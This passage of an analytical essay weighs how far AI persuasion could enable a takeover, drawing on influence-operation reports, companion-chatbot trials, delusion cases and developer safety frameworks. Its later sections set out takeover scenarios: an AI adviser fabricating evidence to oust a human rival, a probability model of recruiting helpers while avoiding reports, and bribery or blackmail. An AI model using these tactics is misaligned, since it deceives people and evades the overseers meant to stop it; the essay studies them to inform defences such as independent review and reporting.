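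The campaigns OpenAI described in October 2026 did better. According to The Record (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, hired local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks. Officials had to publicly deny some of the resulting claims. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little notice.

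An official denial shows that a claim spread, but not how many people believed it. The successes also came from forging documents and recruiting unwitting helpers, which spies did long before AI. AI mostly reduced the cost of writing. Where the operators relied on AI-written comments to win people over directly, they seem to have failed.

OpenAI can only describe the campaigns it caught, which leaves out any that ran on models the operators had downloaded to their own computers. Careful operators are also harder to catch than clumsy ones, so the published cases probably make covert persuasion look less effective than it is. Tadepalli has a similar problem when he asks whether anyone has seen a bot account change a mind. He mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they persuaded anyone. He may be right, but a reader persuaded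 by such an account would probably think a person had written the posts.

### Attention, trust, rivals and time

Simon and Tadepalli both think the main difficulty is getting attention. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Tadepalli contrasts a participant in an experiment, who has agreed to a long and detailed conversation, with a householder about to slam the door on a canvasser. He adds that people willing to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

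Campaigns also have to pay for people's attention, which limits how much cheap text can save them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by the usual methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million would persuade 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000, which is a useful improvement but hardly a new kind of power.

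People who do read a message may not trust it. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, told NPR that she had no idea who was sending them. Jessica Alter, who helps Democrats with technology, thinks AI is a poor way to rescue "channels that people already hate". In an experiment, by contrast, researchers vouch for the conversation, and participants usually assume that nobody is trying to cheat them. North Dakota and California also require a bot to identify itself in its first message, which may make persuasion harder for campaigns.

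Rivals also answer back. In the *Nature* study, bots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries, but no opponent was in the conversation to point this out. During a real campaign, voters who hear praise for a candidate's record will soon hear criticism of it too. If both sides have equally good chatbots, much of their effect cancels out, as with Grace's virtual prosecutors and defence attorneys. And because effects fade within weeks or months, a campaign has to persuade the same people again before polling day.

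None of this helps much against a persuader that people have chosen to talk to. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, gave Science News the example of a chatbot that, when asked about dinner, suggests a dish and mentions that it is Kamala Harris's favourite. The user started the conversation, already trusts the chatbot with small decisions, and isn't expecting politics, so no rival has prepared an answer. The chatbot can also bring the subject up again on later days. A company that makes a popular assistant, or an AI that secretly controlled one, would therefore start with a trusting audience that no political campaign could buy.

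### A month with a companion

Most experiments last minutes, but some people talk to the same chatbot for months. To study longer use, AISI ran a randomised trial, led by Hannah Kirk, with 3,500 people over about a month. The trial tested the effects of relationship-seeking, which Gausen defines as a model's ability to write in ways that encourage users to treat it as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions.

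The researchers varied the models' relationship-seeking with steering vectors, which are adjustments to the activity inside a model that strengthen or weaken a particular tendency. Participants got models with different levels of this trait and spent different amounts of time with them. Because the researchers controlled both the models and the exposure, they could tell what the chatbots caused, which is impossible when simply comparing lonely people who use chatbots a lot with other people.

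Over the month, participants enjoyed the AI's company less but sought it more. Gausen describes a loop in which attachment and distress at separation reinforce each other. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time, but brought no lasting social or psychological benefit and may have taken time away from activities that would have brought one.

Users became most attached to models that sought a relationship only moderately, perhaps because an AI that is too eager for friendship seems false. A developer that simply turned this trait up would overshoot. But one that trained its model on what keeps users coming back could find the level that creates the most attachment without deciding to make people dependent. Gausen warns that training on short-term preferences may select for features that harm users later.

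This trial is better evidence of lasting influence than any ten-minute chat, because the chatbots changed what people wanted and did in their daily lives. But it lasted only a month, and the participants had signed up for a study. They came to want more of the AI, and the trial didn't test whether the AI could use that desire to make them want anything else.

### Delusions and the loss of GPT-4o

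Longer relationships with chatbots have sometimes changed people's beliefs much more. In August 2025, The New York Times described a Canadian recruiter who had asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. He spent about 300 hours talking with it over the next three weeks, and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to government agencies to warn them. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether any of it was real, and its answers kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it after he described the discovery to a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, which answered that it was almost certainly false.

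No ten-minute experiment has produced anything like this. The man acted on a false belief for weeks, with some harm to himself. He repeatedly tried to check it, but mostly with the source that had given it to him. One conversation with an outside source ended the belief, which suggests that the persuasion depended heavily on isolation, as Jim Jones's did.

OpenAI has published the best-known estimate of how common such crises are. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of an unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so those percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively.

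These are large numbers of people, but they don't measure how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is almost five times 0.07 per cent. If ChatGPT's weekly users resembled the rest of the world, about 2.7 million of them would have the illness even if the chatbot had no effect. It may have made some of them worse, and it may have made other people ill who would otherwise have stayed well. Finding out would require comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots. The 0.07 per cent figure also depends on how well OpenAI can recognise a delusion from text. Gausen regards the harms as urgent but calls the understanding of their causes immature.

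Users' attachment to a chatbot became visible in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users found warm and agreeable, with GPT-5. Some users wrote about the change as if a friend had died, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this was hundreds of thousands of people, though some of them probably just liked how the model wrote.

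GPT-4o's users got a large company to reverse a decision about which AI system to keep running, which is a more important effect than most political adverts have. But there is no sign that GPT-4o planned this or organised the protest. People had grown fond of the model and acted for their own reasons when it disappeared.

### Who chose the person and the belief?

Like Blake Lemoine's belief that Google's chatbot was sentient, these cases don't show that an AI could choose whom to affect or what they end up believing. Out of hundreds of millions of users, a small number with particular needs, troubles or enthusiasms became deeply involved, and nobody picked them in advance. Their beliefs also depended heavily on what they brought to the conversation. One person believed they had discovered new mathematics, another that they had found a spirit or a lover, and a third that they had uncovered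 a plot. We would expect this variety from a chatbot that agrees with people and elaborates on their ideas, whereas a persuader with its own aim would bring very different people to the same conclusion.

The AISI trial comes closer to showing that someone could choose whom a chatbot influences, because the researchers assigned people to the models at random and attachment still grew. In the *Nature* study, the researchers chose which candidate the bots would promote, so it is better evidence of whether someone could choose what people are persuaded of. Its effects were much smaller than those in the dramatic cases, which suggests that it is harder to lead people to a conclusion someone else has chosen than to help them further in a direction they were already going.

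An experiment could combine the two. Volunteers would first agree in general terms that the study might try to influence them, then spend several months using a companion chatbot that secretly favoured one of two equally good charities. At the end they would divide some money between the charities. If only the people who had grown attached to the chatbot gave far more to the favoured charity, that would show that an AI can use attachment to steer people towards a chosen option. No published study has yet measured this over months.

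Even an AI that could choose the belief would have trouble influencing particular people this way. If it could give a delusion of its choosing to 0.07 per cent of users, matching OpenAI's figure, its chance of affecting any of ten particular engineers would be about 0.7 per cent, assuming each was as vulnerable as the average user.

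## Working out how much persuasion an AI takeover would need

How much a given level of persuasion should worry us depends on how much human help a takeover would need, and from whom. A 0.7 per cent chance of influencing any of ten particular engineers is useless to an AI that needs all ten and gets one try, but it may be enough for one that can go on to other engineers.

### Control over almost everyone

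On the most demanding view, an AI could take over only if it could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI reserved the top level of persuasion risk, "critical", for a model that could do roughly that. The view is appealing because almost nobody wants to lose control of the future to a machine, and a persuader that wins over one person in a hundred leaves the other 99 opposed.

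But most of those 99 would never get a say. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader asked what a very persuasive AI would do with its power if it still couldn't run a civilisation without humans. Another answered that it would convince everyone that the problem of making AI safe was solved, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. People would have to accept only one claim, which investors, governments and users would all like to be true. The second reader added that the robots would probably arrive in much the same way if AI really were safe, so their arrival would not reveal the deception.

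This plan needs approval from the people who decide whether to deploy such systems, and work from people who may not know what the work is for. It doesn't require persuading the rest of the population, as long as they don't stop it. Near-total control of people's minds would be enough for a catastrophe, but it doesn't seem necessary.

### Ambitious people and company leaders

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a modest advantage over the best human persuaders would be enough, because the AI could help people who already want power to get it. The dictators of the last century could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and Stalin had his build an atomic bomb. An AI that controlled a dictator could use that authority to build machines that would make the dictator unnecessary. Modern surveillance would also make it easier for a future ruler to check that subordinates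 obey.

The essay also suggests that the AI might need to persuade only the head of an AI company. Such people tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards things they helped create. The AI would only have to convince them that it was trustworthy. That would give it enormous reach, because a leading company's models write software that runs almost everywhere, and its chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people.

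This version requires less persuasive skill, but it loses the advantage of many targets because there are few such leaders. None of them could do all this alone, since engineers, security staff and a board would have to cooperate or fail to notice. Leaders have also acted on bad news about their own products. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run of that kind, after a security incident and early signs that a coming model had dangerous hacking skills. That is some evidence against the essay's picture of leaders, but as far as anyone has reported, no model was trying to talk them out of the pause.

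Another reader of the essay imagined a likeable AI of no great intelligence that several talented people grow attached to. Five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trusted each other because they all trusted the AI, could achieve a lot for it. The same reader noted that young engineers and security specialists would be the most useful recruits, but seem unusually resistant to falling for chatbots. This is only an impression from posts the reader had seen, but the people who are easiest to win over may well lack access to anything important.

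### What happens after a refusal

If any one of many people will do, even a weak persuader can succeed by trying often. Suppose an AI asks 300 people, one after another, to help it escape human control, and each has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

*1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.*

Now suppose that each person who refuses has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the request, and that a single report ends the whole attempt. Each request then has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 4.95 per cent chance (0.99 × 0.05) of leading to a report. Otherwise the person refuses and says nothing, and the AI moves on to the next one. Since a report is about five times as likely as a success, it will usually come first:

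*chance of success ≈ 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0495) ≈ 17 per cent.*

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever reports a request | 95% |
| **5% of refusals lead to a report** | **17%** |
| The same, but the AI can ask only 50 people | 16% |
| The same, but each person has a 2% chance of agreeing | 29% |
| The same, but the AI needs three helpers | 0.5% |
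| The same, but the AI knows whom to ask | 68% |
| 20% of refusals lead to a report | 5% |
| 0.1% of refusals lead to a report | 88% |

Once people can report requests, the number of people the AI can reach hardly matters, because the attempt ends after about 17 requests on average. Doubling the AI's persuasive skill helps, but much less than knowing whom to ask. The row for knowing whom to ask assumes that only one person in ten would ever agree, each with a 10 per cent chance of doing so, and that the AI can identify these people and asks only them. The average person is no easier to persuade than before.

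It also matters a great deal whether people's responses are independent. The AI's approach might have a one in five chance of working at all, with 5 per cent of people agreeing if it works and nobody agreeing if it doesn't. Each person's chance of agreeing is still 1 per cent on average, but the chance of at least one success in 300 tries falls from 95 to 20 per cent, even if nobody reports anything.

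The assumption that a single report would end the takeover attempt favors the humans. Colleagues may not believe the report, or may shut down one copy of the system while other copies keep running. How often people report the AI also depends on what it asks for. A request to help it escape would alarm people, but someone who turns down what looks like an ordinary business request would see nothing to report.

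### The adviser who is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers a time when AIs outperform humans at every job that can be done remotely. It predicts that officials will rely on these AIs because doing so works. The AIs in this scenario hardly ever make an alarming request, and the essay argues that it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch.

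Its example is a busy politician whose AI wants to get rid of a longtime human adviser. She once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her that the adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work, a think tank publishes graphs showing how bad his advice has been, and angry emails arrive about an issue the adviser had told her to ignore. The AI fabricated or amplified much of this. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest arguments it can find. The lie resembles the surprising but true things the AI has told her before, so she doesn't think to check it.

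The essay predicts that the AI would get most people to do things that are only slightly crazy, and that this would be enough for a takeover. It doesn't claim that an AI could make people believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

This is compatible with the mathematical limit on persuading a careful listener, which allows one mistake in every hundred decisions made with 99 per cent certainty. If an AI gave a politician 20 pieces of advice every working day, or about 5,000 a year, it could mislead her about 50 times a year without exceeding that limit. She could protect herself by demanding more certainty for the most important decisions, but she would have to recognise which ones those are.

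Two experiments come closer to this situation than a debate about policy does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarise both in the *International AI Safety Report*. In one, an AI tried to make 108 people commit errors as they worked through realistic scenarios with 40,000 words of documents. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points in half an hour, even though they had money at stake. In the other, 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with suggestions from a biased AI. Their opinions shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30 per cent noticed the bias. Neither experiment compared the AI with a human adviser, so they show that a dishonest assistant can do damage, but not that an AI does more damage than a dishonest person would.

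### Human advisers mislead people too

One reader of the essay objected that technical advisers already behave like this. Experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust some of them too much and others too little. This causes real problems but has not destroyed any democracy. The reader expected AI advisers to cause similar problems, unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to them on almost everything. Developers would also probably restrict their models' answers on the biggest questions, such as whether AI is safe.

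The essay's author answered that human advisers have been tolerable for reasons that may not apply to AI. A human adviser rarely influences many decision-makers at once, and the politician still does most of the thinking about whether the advice is true and what the adviser stands to gain. An AI could advise the politician, her staff and her opponents at the same time. It would also summarise the documents and conversations from which she might learn that it was wrong.

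The critic then agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs this capable, but said that "persuasion" was the wrong word, since the scenario hardly depends on how persuasive the AI is. That seems right, so experiments on how far a chatbot moves opinions in 14 minutes have little bearing on this scenario. It would be more useful to know how often officials check what an AI tells them, and whether they check more carefully when the stakes are high.

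There are early signs that people don't always check what AI tells them. Another reader pointed to a case in Britain, where police banned Israeli fans from a football match partly because of evidence invented by an AI, including a visit the team had never made. The AI wasn't trying to persuade anybody, and people found the mistake. According to the reader, the local police chief resigned. An AI that planned its lies would presumably avoid ones that people could expose by looking up past matches.

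The essay also considers whether a rival AI would reveal the truth. The rival would have to be in a position to see the lie and be inclined to reveal it. Even then, the politician might conclude that AIs always disagree, and so carry on as before. Politicians who stop trusting AI altogether may lose to competitors who still use it, which is the essay's strongest reason to doubt that suspicion will protect people for long.

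### People with persuasive tools

All these scenarios involve an AI with aims of its own. In 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI persuasion could do great damage before such an AI exists, because people would use it on each other. His examples included chatbots that argue for an ideology, news feeds that select what people see, and a "coach" that listens to a conversation and advises one side on what to say next.

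He argues that because political and religious movements compete for followers, those with better tools would keep more of their members and recruit more new ones. Large movements would also have more money and data for improving the tools, so the world might end up with fewer, stronger and more uniform ideologies. Societies divided in this way would be worse at noticing and solving problems, including the problem of controlling AI. The chance to prevent a takeover could therefore disappear years before the takeover happened.

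Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve gradually, with defences improving too, and did not think they were likely to drive the world mad. But he thought small gains could matter, such as a coach making each request 30 per cent more likely to succeed. In the calculation above, that gain would raise a 17 per cent chance to about 21 per cent. The same gain would matter much more to a movement that makes millions of requests and doesn't mind if people talk about them.

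This argument requires only a slow decline in how well people reason together, so the lack of a visible swing in the 2026 midterms doesn't refute it. A slow decline is also hard to test for. Kokotajlo thought public reasoning had already got worse in the age of the internet. One reader replied that printing and radio may have spread more truth as more people gained access to them, and that the same could happen with AI. Neither had a measurement that could settle the disagreement.

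### Money, work and threats

An AI that can offer people something doesn't have to change what they believe. If it can pay, it needs only people who want the money. If the task also looks ordinary, hardly anyone will report it, so even an AI with very little charm would probably find someone to do it. Payment works less well for acts that are obviously criminal or dangerous. It also leaves records, and the AI has to get the money from somewhere.

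Useful work may be a better substitute for persuasion than money is. People give access to systems that help them, without being asked. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending the company against other models. A model with that job would already have much of the access that the sealed AI in Yudkowsky's scenario must persuade its guard to grant. The company has good reasons for this plan, since human staff could not keep up with attacks by AI, but the plan depends on the models being trustworthy.

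An AI could also use threats. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI agents, which can act as well as talk, could order presents for the people they want to influence, or blackmail them. Blackmail requires a damaging secret rather than a good argument. But it gives the victim a strong reason to want the AI switched off, so they may be more likely to report it than someone offered a bribe.

Persuasion is still necessary when no payment would be enough, or when the person would refuse if they understood what they were doing. But because persuasion has substitutes, evidence that people are hard to persuade is only partly reassuring about AI takeovers. Someone can therefore take the danger seriously while doubting that extreme persuasion is possible. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* itself predicts that an AI would have much quicker ways of gaining power than working through politicians.

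### How developers and governments rate the risk

In 2023, OpenAI tracked four risks under its Preparedness Framework: persuasion, hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and models acting on their own. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria. The last criterion, that the harm be immediate or irremediable, is a sensible reason to exclude political propaganda, which works slowly and often wears off. It is a much weaker reason if the danger is that an AI talks one employee into doing something irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the company's reasoning unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he did not think this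 excused OpenAI from watching for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, separately objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). This matters for persuasion because extra training after a model's general training has raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in model size has.

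OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document lists harmful manipulation alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The older framework remains the company's foundation for managing the most serious risks, so OpenAI may have made the change more because of the law than because it sees the danger differently.

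OpenAI also relies on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, under the latest version models should be honest, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and not get round a prohibition by acting indirectly. Getting a human to do the forbidden thing would presumably count as acting indirectly. These are good rules, but they offer little protection against a model that has learned not to follow them, which is the case that matters for a takeover.

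Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. This is less demanding than OpenAI's old top level, which required the ability to convince almost anyone, because a model could do severe harm with less persuasive ability than that. Google calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, because it expects the harm to come slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

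Google's threshold covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others. The framework requires protective measures against such misuse only when Google releases the model outside the company. An AI that manipulated Google's own staff would fall under a different part of the framework, on models that might undermine human control. But the warning level there is based on a model's stealth and its awareness of its situation, not its persuasiveness. Neither part therefore sets a persuasion threshold for the adviser scenario, in which the AI has its own aims and misleads the people in charge of it.

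Testing for the threshold is also difficult. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the tests on 10,000 people that Akbulut and colleagues reported. Success on one topic did not predict success on another, and the AI was least effective on health. Finding that a model is bad at manipulating investment decisions is therefore weak evidence that it could not manipulate a government official or a security engineer.

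In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or effective outside the laboratory, and noted that only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. They thought the risk could rise sharply as models improve and people come to depend on them, or level off because real life is complicated. Their review came out before the experiments in which AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers, so its judgement that AI at least matches non-experts in conversation now understates how persuasive AI is. The evidence from outside the laboratory is still weak.

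### Defences that don't depend on spotting the lie

Teaching people to recognise manipulation may not help much. Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence for every proposed remedy. Labels that identify content as AI-generated have not reduced manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are as easy to deceive as anyone else. Defences that limit what one successful lie can achieve are more promising.

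Limiting an AI's reach is one safeguard, because a system that talks to fewer people is less likely to find one who will agree and has less opportunity to influence everyone around a decision-maker at once. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends that governments avoid giving all copies of an AI a large shared memory, which would make it easier for the copies to coordinate a story. In the calculation with 300 people, however, making reports more common protects better than reducing the number of people. An organisation can encourage reports by making them easy and never punishing anyone for a false alarm.

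Second opinions help only if they are independent. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of persuading any one official, and an action needs two signatures. If the officials judge independently, the chance of getting both is 1 in 10,000. If the second official reads the same AI's summary and has a 50 per cent chance of signing once the first has, the chance is 1 in 200, which is fifty times higher. The politician in the essay had half a dozen sources, but they all traced back to the AI. A useful second opinion would come from someone who had read the original documents, or from a different company's AI with no reason to protect the first.

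The most reliable protection is probably a rule that no single person can waive, however convinced they are. Banks use such rules so that one deceived or corrupt employee can't empty the vault. OpenAI now has a rule with a similar effect for its strongest models. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts several teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An AI that wanted to continue would have to convince several people quickly, and they would be expected to pause it if they were still unsure.

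Rules like these slow people down, and competing organisations will want to drop them. The delay is much smaller if the rules cover only the few irreversible decisions, such as giving a system control of its own security. But somebody has to choose which decisions to include, and a trusted AI adviser may draft the list.
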